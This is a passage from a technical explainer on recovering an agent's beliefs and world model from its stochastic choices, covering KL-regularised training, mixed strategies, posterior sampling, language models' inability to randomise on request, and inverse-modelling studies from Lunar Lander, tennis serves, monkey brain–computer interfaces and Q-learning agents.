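- The developers may have used no penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think. There is then no λ, and the log-ratio depends on how long training lasted.
- The observer may choose the wrong reference. Comparing the final model with the base model would attribute the effects of imitation to the reward.
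- The training method may discard the size of the rewards, as Hamidieh and colleagues say of two of theirs. If it rescales them separately for each prompt, a λ measured on one goal doesn't apply to another.
- The penalty may use the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then λπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For chances of 0.65 and 0.35, equal reference odds and λ = 0.05, the trained odds are about 12 to 1, and the log-ratio method would give a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.3.

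The reward may also measure something other than success. Slocum and colleagues show that when the reward comes from human comparisons of two answers, the optimal policy is proportional to the reference probability times s^(1/λ), where s is the share of raters who prefer the answer. If 80% of raters prefer "left", the log-ratio method returns ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, whether turning left gives the robot a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of success.

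## What can be inferred when the agent randomises on purpose?

The randomness discussed so far comes from noise, sampling software or training. An agent can also randomise because it benefits from doing so. What an observer can learn from its choice frequencies then depends on why it randomises.

### Mixing to stay unpredictable

In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each secretly choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) uses a version with unequal prizes, where Row wants to match and Column wants to differ:

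| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets k, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 | Row gets 2, Column gets 1 |

In a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, each player randomises so that the other can't gain by changing strategy. If Row plays Top with probability t, Column earns t + 2(1 − t) on average from Left and 2t + (1 − t) from Right. These are equal only when t = ½. If Column plays Left with probability c, Row earns kc + (1 − c) from Top and c + 2(1 − c) from Bottom, and these are equal when c = 1/k.

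Raising Row's prize k therefore leaves Row's frequencies unchanged but makes Column play Left less often, 25% of the time at k = 4 compared with 50% at k = 2. In equilibrium, a player's frequencies depend on the opponent's prizes. An observer who applied the softmax formula to Column's choices at k = 4 would conclude that Right was worth more to Column than Left, although the two are worth the same.

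Equilibrium frequencies can still carry information about transition probabilities. Suppose the robot can guard one of two machines, A or B, while a saboteur attacks one of them. An attack on a guarded machine always fails, and an attack on an unguarded one succeeds with probability 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The saboteur has no preferred target when the robot guards A two thirds of the time. An observer who sees this frequency and assumes equilibrium can work out that an attack on A is twice as likely to succeed as one on B when the target is unguarded. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same frequency, so the observer learns only the ratio.

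The equilibrium assumption is often wrong for people. When Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a version of the unequal game with the payoff ratios of k = 8, 96% of the people in Row's position played Top, compared with the 50% that equilibrium requires. The players responded to their own prize, as a softmax agent would.

An either-or goal has no opponent, so an agent that only wants to succeed has no reason to be unpredictable. An agent that wanted to hide p from the observer could flip a coin at every threshold, but its regret would then reach about ½, and Cifuentes's theorem doesn't apply when regret is that high.

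### Sampling from a belief

An agent that is unsure about its environment may randomise to learn more about it. In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible value of p from its belief before each decision and acts as if that value were true. It therefore chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best.

Suppose the robot starts with all values of p equally likely and then sees s successes and f failures. Its belief is then a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. In the single-trial goal, it bets on a successful repair whenever the value it draws is above ½. For a Beta(a, b) belief with whole-number parameters, the probability of this is

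P(at most a − 1 heads in a + b − 1 flips of a fair coin).

After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the robot bets on success 11% of the time. After 30 in 100, it does so only about once in 36,000 decisions, despite the same success rate. After 44 in 100, it does so 12% of the time, almost as often as after 3 in 10. We therefore can't separate the robot's estimate from its uncertainty using a single betting frequency.

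The robot's frequencies of left turns at several thresholds can reveal its whole belief about p. For each threshold k, there is a value of p at which the two branches are equally likely to succeed. With 20 trials, this value is about 0.328 for k = 6 and 0.377 for k = 7. The robot turns left if the p it draws is below this value, so its frequency of left turns equals the probability it assigns to p being below it. The value rises with k, so each threshold shows the robot's belief at a different point.

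The table shows two robots that sample from their beliefs, and the matching robot from earlier, which knows that p is 0.35 and picks each branch in proportion to its chance of success:

| Threshold k | Belief after 6 successes in 18 | Belief after 69 successes in 198 | Matching, p known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
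| 8 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The first and last columns are nearly identical, so with 20 trials an observer could easily mistake a robot that knows p exactly for one that has seen only 18 attempts. The observer can tell them apart by using deeper goals. With 20 trials, both curves rise from 10% to 90% over a range of about 0.27 in k/n. With 2,000 trials, the matching robot's curve rises within a range of about 0.03, because one branch soon becomes almost certain to succeed. The other robot's curve stays as wide as before, because a deeper goal doesn't make it any surer of p. Curves produced by softmax noise also narrow with depth, so the observer can use the same test to check whether an agent is uncertain or noisy.

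The curve describes the robot's belief, which may be wrong. Suppose the true p is 0.45. On a goal with 2,000 trials and a threshold of 800, "more than 800" is almost certain to succeed, but the robot that has seen 18 attempts chooses "at most 800" about 69% of the time. Its regret is above ½, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the true p.

### Randomising in place of memory

Randomness can also help an agent that can't tell where it is. In the example from Cifuentes described earlier, two states look the same but require different actions, so an agent without memory must randomise to reach its target.

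Let the two similar states be s₁ and s₂, the target s₃, and the actions a and b. Suppose the agent starts in s₁, a leads from s₁ to s₂, b leads from s₂ to s₃, and the wrong action leaves the agent where it is. If the agent takes a with probability x in either state, it needs 1/x + 1/(1 − x) moves on average, which is 4 at x = ½ and about 11 at x = 0.9. An agent with memory could reach s₃ in two moves without randomising, by taking a and then b.

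If the agent only has to arrive eventually, every x between 0 and 1 works equally well, and an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the frequency. If the agent wants to arrive quickly, the frequency does depend on them. Suppose a works only a quarter of the time in s₁, while b always works in s₂. The fastest memoryless policy then takes a two thirds of the time, because it needs more attempts at the step that often fails. In general, the best odds of a over b are the square root of b's success probability divided by a's. An observer who assumed that the agent favours the more reliable action would wrongly conclude that a is more reliable than b.

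### A taste for mixing

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) presents an economic model in which people randomise because they prefer a mixture to any single option. A person considers every lottery they could create by randomising over a menu and chooses the best one.

A robot's preferences fit the model if, for example, it values a mixture of jobs by multiplying the mixture's average speed score by its average safety score. Suppose job A scores 4 for speed and 1 for safety, and job B scores 1 for speed and 4 for safety. Either job alone is worth 4. Choosing each half the time gives an average of 2.5 on both scores, so the mixture is worth 6.25.

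The robot's frequencies barely respond to how good each job is on its own. If A's speed rises to 16, A alone is worth four times as much as B, but under the best mixture the robot chooses A only 63% of the time. However fast A becomes, its share never exceeds two thirds. An observer who assumed softmax noise would greatly underestimate the difference in value.

The observer can test for this kind of mixing by removing an option. In softmax and every other random utility model, removing an option never makes any remaining option less likely, a property called *regularity*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that deliberate mixing must violate regularity somewhere, unless the agent never really randomises. If we add a job C, which scores 3 for speed and 1.8 for safety, to the example with A's speed at 4, the robot still divides its choices equally between A and B. Without B, the robot always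 chooses C. A's share falls from 50% to zero because A was useful only in combination with B.

Experiments suggest that many people randomise deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries. They asked some questions three times in a row and told participants in advance that they would do so. Even so, 71% of participants changed their answer at least once, and 79% of those who changed said they did it deliberately. When the researchers offered a simulated coin flip for a small fee, 29% paid for it at least once.

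Almost all of this randomising occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, but the difference in expected utility between the lotteries predicted it poorly. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a random utility model in which a person's tastes shift between consecutive questions.

An agent that cares only about its chance of success gains nothing by randomising, because a mixture's chance of success is an average of its branches' chances. The observer's problem arises when the agent also cares about something else, such as variety. If such an agent used the same 60–40 split at every threshold, the observer would learn nothing about p, and the agent's regret could reach 0.6.

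### Several beliefs in one agent

An agent may also seem to randomise because it doesn't always act on the same belief. Suppose that before each decision the robot settles on p = 0.2 with probability 0.6 and on p = 0.5 with probability 0.4, then chooses the better branch without any noise. With 20 trials, it switches at threshold 4 under the first belief and at threshold 10 under the second. The frequency of left turns therefore rises from 0 to 0.6 at threshold 4 and to 1 at threshold 10.

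The table compares this robot with one that always believes p is 0.35 but chooses noisily:

| Threshold k | One belief, softmax β = 4 | One belief, softmax β = 1 | Two beliefs, no noise | Two beliefs, softmax β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.86 |
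| 12 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.97 |

The curve of softmax choices is steepest near the middle when the agent has one belief, but nearly flat there when it has two, even if each belief comes with some noise. The two steps in the curve are visible only if the beliefs are far enough apart to give different switching points at the depth of the goals. For example, beliefs of 0.33 and 0.37 both give a switching point of 7 with 20 trials, but give 66 and 74 with 200 trials.

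The estimates are misleading if the observer doesn't look for steps. A majority vote puts this robot's switching point at 4 and the estimate of p at 0.175. If the weights of the two beliefs were reversed, the switching point would be 10 and the estimate 0.475. Nayebi's method of summing the frequencies gives 0.295, which is close to the average of the two beliefs, but neither belief is that repairs work about 30% of the time.

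Economists distinguish noise in beliefs from noise in actions in a similar way. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) models players whose beliefs about their opponents vary at random but who always choose the best action given their current belief, so they never choose an action that no belief could justify. The option "more than 20 successes in 20 trials" provides a similar test for the robot. It is impossible under any belief about p, so a robot with varying beliefs but no noise in its actions never chooses it, while a softmax robot sometimes does.

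Another approach is to ask people what they believe. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) recorded both actions and stated beliefs in a series of two-player games to study each source of randomness separately.

A language model that reasons before it answers may well have mixed beliefs, since its reasoning may reach a different estimate each time. The earlier example with three opening steps gives a stepped curve of this kind, which rises at thresholds 5, 7 and 8. An observer who can read the reasoning can group the replies by opening step and estimate p separately for each group.

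### Can language models randomise when asked?

The interpretations above assume that an agent can carry out the mixture it intends. Without outside help, language models usually can't. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. As the requested probability rose, every model switched almost abruptly from "0" to "1". When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum had almost no effect.

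Gu and colleagues found the same failure as with random digits when they asked two Qwen3 and two Gemini models for random decimals and draws from a bell curve. They also asked three newer Gemini models to act as a security patrol, choosing one of four servers to inspect. They told the models to choose each server equally often so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. An attacker who knew a model's frequencies and attacked the server it inspected least would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. Against a uniform patrol, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time.

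In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks, half text and half image-based, that called for a random choice between equivalent options. They repeated each task 50 times at a temperature of 1, with reasoning turned off, and scored the answers from 0 (always the same) to 1 (perfectly even). On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 when the prompts were in Chinese.

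The language of the question also affected simple coin flips. GPT-5.1 split its answers 84 to 16 in English and 54 to 46 in Chinese. If these frequencies reflected a belief about the coin, the model would have to believe that a coin's fairness depends on the language of the question.

Reasoning first doesn't reliably help models match a target probability. Foster gave six models nine different target probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the two options had unequal probabilities and the models could reason first, four of the six always chose the likelier option, and the other two nearly always did. Qwen3.8 had an average error of 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned.

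Showing the models their previous answers changes the pattern. When Foster asked for one option a third of the time and let Gemma 4 see its earlier choices, it chose that option exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would produce that count in only about 12. These choices are far from random, but their frequency reveals the requested probability quite well. The method is unreliable in general, because the three commercial models Foster tested still nearly always chose the likelier option.

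### Supplying the randomness

Models do much better when someone else provides the random number. Gu and colleagues gave models a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to pick a digit. The models divided the range into ten equal parts and picked the digit for the part containing the number. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniformity. Converting the number into a draw from a bell curve takes harder arithmetic, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed that test.

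Models could also work through the steps of a random number generator if the prompt supplied the code and a starting value, or *seed*. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time. When the models had to choose their own seeds, they chose some more often than others, and the bias returned. Even running real code didn't always remove the bias, because the software could restart with the same seed on every call.

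*String Seed of Thought*, a 2025 paper, describes a prompting method of the same name in which the model writes a random string and then uses a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. With this method, highly capable models came close to the requested probabilities. A long string can contain enough randomness even if each character is quite predictable, so this result need not conflict with what Gu and colleagues found about seeds. Suppose a model writes 20 independent binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.9. The number of ones is odd with probability 0.494, which is almost a fair coin flip. Real models' characters won't be fully independent, so they may need longer strings.

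*Flipping Against All Odds* introduced *verbalised rejection sampling*, which combines outside randomness with the model's own. Suppose the model should answer "1" 30% of the time. A program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result, 0 or 1. The model should always accept a 0 and accept a 1 with probability 3/7. If it rejects the result, the program flips again. Among the accepted results, 30% are ones.

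The researchers tested this on four models with 101 target probabilities. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap between the requested and actual frequencies fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The coin provides much of the randomness, but the model still has to randomise when it decides whether to accept a 1. It always accepts a 0. To measure the effect of the prompt's wording, the researchers also tried a similar prompt that always proposed a 1, and the average gap was 12 points. The wording therefore explains part of the improvement, and the random proposals explain much of the rest.

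### Language models in mixed-strategy games

In a game, an agent has to choose a good mixture of actions and carry it out. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) isolated the decision to randomise by giving models random options generated by a computer. Foster used an unequal game of matching pennies to test both how well models choose a mixture and how well they carry it out.

In Row's position, the equilibrium strategy is to play Top half the time, whatever the prize k. All six models played Top more often as k rose, and at k = 8 they played it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. At least one model departed from the equilibrium even after working it out. Foster read a sample of replies from k = 4 and k = 8, and all 16 from Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium mixture and then gave a reason for choosing one action.

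Access to a random number generator largely fixed the problem of carrying out a mixture. In the task with nine target probabilities, the models' average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, the benefit depended on whether the models used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the generator in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8 and still favoured Top.

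The game also produced frequencies that matched deliberate mixing without any mixing taking place. At k = 2, equilibrium requires playing Top half the time. Gemma 4 played Top exactly 50% of the time because it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. An observer who swaps labels and positions, as earlier sections recommend, should therefore check the results for each version of the prompt separately before treating a frequency near 50% as a sign of indifference or deliberate mixing.

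### Knowing a distribution without sampling from it

A model's failure to produce a requested distribution doesn't show that it lacks the distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they exchanged the two probabilities, it switched to B, so it had read the instruction. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every method that asked for one choice per call. (The error here is the share of probability on the wrong answers.)

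In those tasks the prompt contained the distribution, so a correct description shows only that the model understood the prompt. The researchers' survey experiment is closer to the problem of recovering a world model, because GPT-4o had to draw on what it had learned in training. They asked it to predict how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions. The error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 invented people, one at a time, and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. The direct estimates were far from perfect, but someone who saw only the simulated answers would have thought GPT-4o knew much less than it did.

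An observer trying to recover p therefore makes a mistake by asking a language model to bet on a repair as often as the repair would succeed. A model that believes p is 0.3 might never bet on success, and the observer would estimate p as zero. The observer can instead have the model choose between betting on the repair and entering lotteries with known chances of winning, as described earlier. The model then picks the option it thinks more likely to win and doesn't have to randomise.

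## Has an internal model been recovered from noisy behaviour?

Researchers have recovered internal models from the noisy behaviour of people, animals and artificial agents, but each time they fixed much about the agent in advance. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that an observer who assumes nothing about an agent's goals, beliefs or way of planning can't infer anything useful from its behaviour. They suggest dividing the agent's properties into those the observer fixes and those the observer infers. The studies below differ in which properties they fix, and some also look inside the agent.

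### Players who misjudge a game's physics

Reddy and colleagues' method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses several tasks whose rewards the observer knows. Any guess about the dynamics a person believes in implies a value for each action, and the softmax function turns these values into action probabilities. The method searches for the guess that makes the person's recorded actions on all the tasks as likely as possible. It sets the choice sensitivity to 1, so the scale of the rewards determines how noisy the person's choices are assumed to be.

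The researchers first assigned false beliefs to simulated users and tested whether the method could recover them. It did so accurately, and did better with more tasks. Then 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The game's physics depends on seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, so the method had at most seven numbers to find.

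The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The fitted physics ran more slowly than the real game, and under it forces are weaker and the players' actions are closer to optimal.

Nobody knows what the players believed, so the researchers checked the result indirectly. A program used the fitted physics to work out where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take them there in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

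Mistaken beliefs could explain these results, but so could slow reactions. A player who knows the true speed but can't keep up may act much like one who thinks the game is slower. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for both kinds of player. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

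### When the costs are unknown too

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried to infer an agent's beliefs and its costs together. Their agent is a simulated forager in a task that neuroscientists also give to animals. It moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears at random. Coloured cues hint at whether a box contains food, and the forager presses a button to open it. It plans nearly optimally, with a little softmax noise, but its beliefs about the boxes are wrong:

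| Chance per time step | True value | Forager's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The forager loses 0.3 with each press and 0.2 with each move, on a scale where food is worth 1. The researchers gave their method everything the forager did and saw over 5,000 time steps. They also gave it the structure of the task, so it only had to estimate the parameter values.

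The estimates were close, but the method overestimated how often the forager expected food to appear, underestimated how often it expected food to disappear, and overestimated the penalty for each press. These errors offset one another, because expecting more food gives the forager more reason to press, while a higher penalty gives it less. When the researchers simulated a second forager with these estimates, it behaved almost exactly like the first.

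An observer may be unable to separate a forager's beliefs from its costs using a single type of decision. If we ignore the future, the value of a press is the chance of food minus the cost of pressing. A forager that believes the chance is 0.6 and has a cost of 0.3 values a press at 0.3, and so does one that believes the chance is 0.7 and has a cost of 0.4. At the noise level in this study, both would press rather than do nothing 82% of the time. The full task gives the observer more evidence, since the forager's beliefs also affect how long it waits before it returns to an empty box. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

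In this study, the known task structure and the softmax model of choice made it possible to identify the agent's internal model. The simulation shows that the method works when both are right. Wu and colleagues propose using it on real animals, but no one can directly observe an animal's beliefs to check the result.

### What tennis servers believe

Rawat and Rust's tennis example comes from *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024). The study covers ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves for each pairing.

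The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The choice depends on the server's beliefs about how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. The researchers describe these beliefs with 32 numbers and the softmax noise with one more.

The fitted noise was very small, which strongly affects the inferred beliefs. With a choice sensitivity of 1,000, for example, if one direction raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, the server should choose it about 22,000 times as often as the other. A 60–40 split would mean that the server thinks the two directions' chances differ by only 0.0004. So the model can explain a server who mixes directions only if that server believes they are almost equally good. The results of the serves suggest that the directions are not almost equally good for most of these players.

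The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server plans. The researchers fitted one model in which the server tries to win each serve, one in which he tries to win each point, and one in which he plans for the whole service game. The fitted beliefs imply a chance of winning the game, which we can compare with the record:

| Server and receiver | Games the server won | Implied chance, planning for the point | Implied chance, planning for the game |
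|---|---|---|---|
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

Most of these players are far too pessimistic if they plan for the whole game, but if they plan for one point, their beliefs are about right overall, though wrong about particular directions. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the point model fitted best for four pairings, the serve model for three and the game model for one. For the other two pairings, a plain statistical description of the serves fitted better than all three models.

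Anderson and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs, rather than poor planning, explain most of the chances these players miss. They calculate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 91% by always choosing the best direction. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so a player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

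There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers fitted the beliefs to the results of the serves as well as to the servers' choices, so the estimates are a compromise between what happened and what would justify the choices, rather than beliefs recovered from choices alone. Second, the calculation assumes that the receiver's behaviour stays the same. A server may know that one direction works better and still avoid overusing it, because receivers would learn to expect it. In the model, this restraint would look like a belief that the directions are equally good.

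The directions may also be closer to equally good than this study suggests, and if they are equally good, there is no mistaken belief to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. In equilibrium, every direction a server uses wins equally often, and men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Higher-ranked players came closer still. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to a model that includes body serves, the score and the direction of earlier serves.

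### When behaviour alone is not enough

In Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, the observers could see neural activity as well as behaviour. Two monkeys moved a computer cursor through a brain–computer interface, which recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex. The researchers had chosen the rule that turned this activity into movement:

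new cursor state = A × previous cursor state + B × neural activity + b,

where the state consists of the cursor's position and velocity, and A, B and b are fixed tables of numbers. So the researchers knew the true dynamics exactly.

The monkeys hit nearly every target, but sometimes by a roundabout route. Random noise could explain these errors. Golub and colleagues tested another explanation, that each monkey had its own, slightly wrong version of A, B and b. They assumed that a monkey always aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor is, then looked for the version that best fitted the monkey's neural activity.

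The internal models explained about 65% of the cursor's aiming errors on trials not used for fitting (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Much of what looked like noise was therefore consistent with a wrong model.

The cursor's movements alone did not reveal this. When the researchers fitted internal models to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, the models explained almost none of the errors. They also scrambled the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor. Every movement stayed the same, but the models no longer explained the errors. Many patterns of activity move the real cursor identically but would move it differently under the monkey's version of the rule, and an observer who sees only the cursor can't tell those patterns apart.

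The result also depends heavily on the assumption about aiming. The method searches for a reading of the neural activity that points at the target, and such a reading might exist even if the monkey's brain contains nothing like a second set of A, B and b. Golub and colleagues found that several forms of internal model explained the errors about equally well, including one in which the monkey doesn't predict the cursor's present position. They have separate evidence that the monkeys do predict it. Their commands pointed closer to the target from the cursor's current position than from the last position the monkeys had been able to see, 100 to 133 milliseconds earlier.

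*Constraints on neural redundancy*, a later paper from the same group, used the method to estimate which patterns of activity would have no effect on the cursor according to the animal's own model.

### Inverting the Bellman equation

Artificial agents are much easier to look inside. Richens and colleagues tested extraction on agents with an explicit learned model, so their experiment couldn't show that an agent trained without such a model ends up containing one. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained without an explicit model.

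Their agents learned by a form of Q-learning. A *Q-value* is the total reward that an agent expects if it takes a certain action now and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent has a Q-value for each combination of state, action and goal. Q-learning adjusts these values through experience, without estimating transition probabilities.

The *Bellman equation* links the Q-values to the dynamics. For action a in state s and goal g,

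Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(g, s′), where M(g, s′) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The reward for arriving in s′ is r, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is the weight on future rewards. Ordinary Q-learning uses the environment's transitions to find Q, whereas Letcher and colleagues hold Q fixed and find P, a procedure they call *P-learning*.

For a given state and action, each goal gives one equation. Together, these equations form a linear system, MP = Q. The matrix M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, P lists the unknown transition probabilities, and Q lists the action's value for each goal.

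Suppose an attempted repair can leave the machine working, leave it broken or wreck the robot. The robot has two goals, to finish the repair and to show the fault to a trainee, with these invented values:

| Goal | Value if working | Value if broken | Value if wrecked | Q-value of a repair attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the repair | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Show the fault | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 |

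The first row alone doesn't determine the chances of the three outcomes. Chances of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 give a Q-value of 0.71, but so do 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The second goal distinguishes them, because the first set gives a Q-value of 0.72 and the second set gives 0.58. The chances also have to add up to 1, so the two goals leave only one solution.

### How many goals make the solution unique?

The system MP = Q has at most one solution if M has full column rank, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many goals as states. Letcher and colleagues prove that with that many goals, almost any choice of rewards gives M full column rank.

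An observer who knows more about the environment needs fewer goals. If each action has at most N possible outcomes and the observer knows what they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost any rewards. An observer who doesn't know which outcomes are possible needs 2N − 1 goals.

In a deterministic environment, the observer needs only one goal to recover the model. Each action leads to a single next state, so the list of Q-values for that action must equal one of M's columns, and the observer only has to find which one. This works as long as no two columns are the same. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so their columns match. Adding a small random amount to each state's reward breaks such ties.

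Data from more policies or discount rates can't in general replace data from more goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states that an observer can't identify from a single goal, even with the Q-values of every policy at every discount rate.

Real agents have imperfect Q-values. In a deterministic environment, recovery is still exact if the errors are small compared with the differences between columns. In a random environment, the errors carry over to the estimated probabilities and can become much larger if one column is nearly a combination of others.

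### One, four and twenty goals in FourRooms

FourRooms is a small maze with 68 open cells, arranged as four rooms joined by narrow gaps. Letcher and colleagues made three versions and trained ten agents for each number of goals. After extracting a model, they used it to plan for two new tasks:

| Version | What an action does | Training goals | Return when planning with the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
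| Deterministic | Moves the agent as chosen | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Moves the agent as chosen half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the first version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results are close to what the theory predicts. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random amounts to the rewards to make a single goal sufficient. In the windy version, they restricted the extraction procedure to five possible outcomes per action: the agent stays in place or moves to one of four neighbouring cells. With this restriction, four goals should be enough. So part of the recovered model came from the researchers' knowledge of the maze.

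The teleporting result is more surprising, because the general theorem requires 68 goals and the procedure had no list of possible outcomes. One likely reason is that most transitions in this version are still deterministic. Probabilities also can't be negative and must add up to 1, which rules out many wrong answers. The planning test was also fairly easy in one of the two new tasks, where stepping on any teleporting cell ended the episode without reward, so a planner could avoid those cells without knowing where they led.

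### Four goals in Reacher

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its angles and speeds vary continuously, so the theorem for this kind of goal would require infinitely many goals. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each of which was to move the fingertip to a certain point.

The extracted model was far more accurate than the Q-values it came from. Adjusted for how much each quantity varies, the mean squared error was 0.57 for the Q-values and 0.00012 for the model. This is possible because P-learning needs the Q-values to agree with one another under the right dynamics, and training pushes them towards that agreement. If an agent overvalues both a position and the actions that lead to it, the observer can still work out where those actions lead.

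The researchers then planned inside the extracted model for three new tasks: reaching a more distant point, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular speed. The results were close to optimal on all three, although training had rewarded only the fingertip's position. Across 42 network sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

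A further test used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, measured by squared error. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But both extractions started from the same assumption, that an action barely changes the state, so the method may have caused some of the shared error.

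These experiments are the best evidence so far that an agent trained without a model can contain an accurate one, but they are not evidence that an observer could recover it from the agent's choices. The method uses the agent's Q-values, which contain much more information than sampled choices. Even a softmax agent's exact choice probabilities reveal only the differences between its Q-values. The observer also has to know the rewards, the discount rate and the policy.

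### What about language models?

Letcher and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover agents without Q-values. A language model's token scores are a poor substitute because they partly reflect how common a word is.

The existing tests of the goal-switching algorithm don't fill this gap either. Richens and colleagues tested it in small artificial worlds, as did Lu and colleagues, and neither group tried it on a language model. The evidence about language models comes from studies of related questions. For example, Jang and colleagues found, as described earlier, that a model can describe a distribution much better than its choices reproduce it.

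In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted a random utility model with normal noise to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, posing each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. The fit shows what a language model seems to prefer, but an observer still needs the bets and lotteries described earlier to learn what probability the language model assigns to an event.

The observer can also check whether choices between bets and lotteries are consistent. The observer finds the lottery that the model treats as equal to a bet on the repair succeeding, then does the same for a bet on it failing. The two lotteries' chances of winning should add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.45 and 0.70, which add up to 1.15. No single value of p fits both, so the model probably prefers bets on repairs to lotteries for some reason other than p. If that preference adds the same amount to both figures,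 the observer can subtract 0.075 from each and estimate p as 0.375. If it doesn't, the correction is wrong, and the observer can't detect the error from these two figures alone.

### Rebuilding a map from a model's routes

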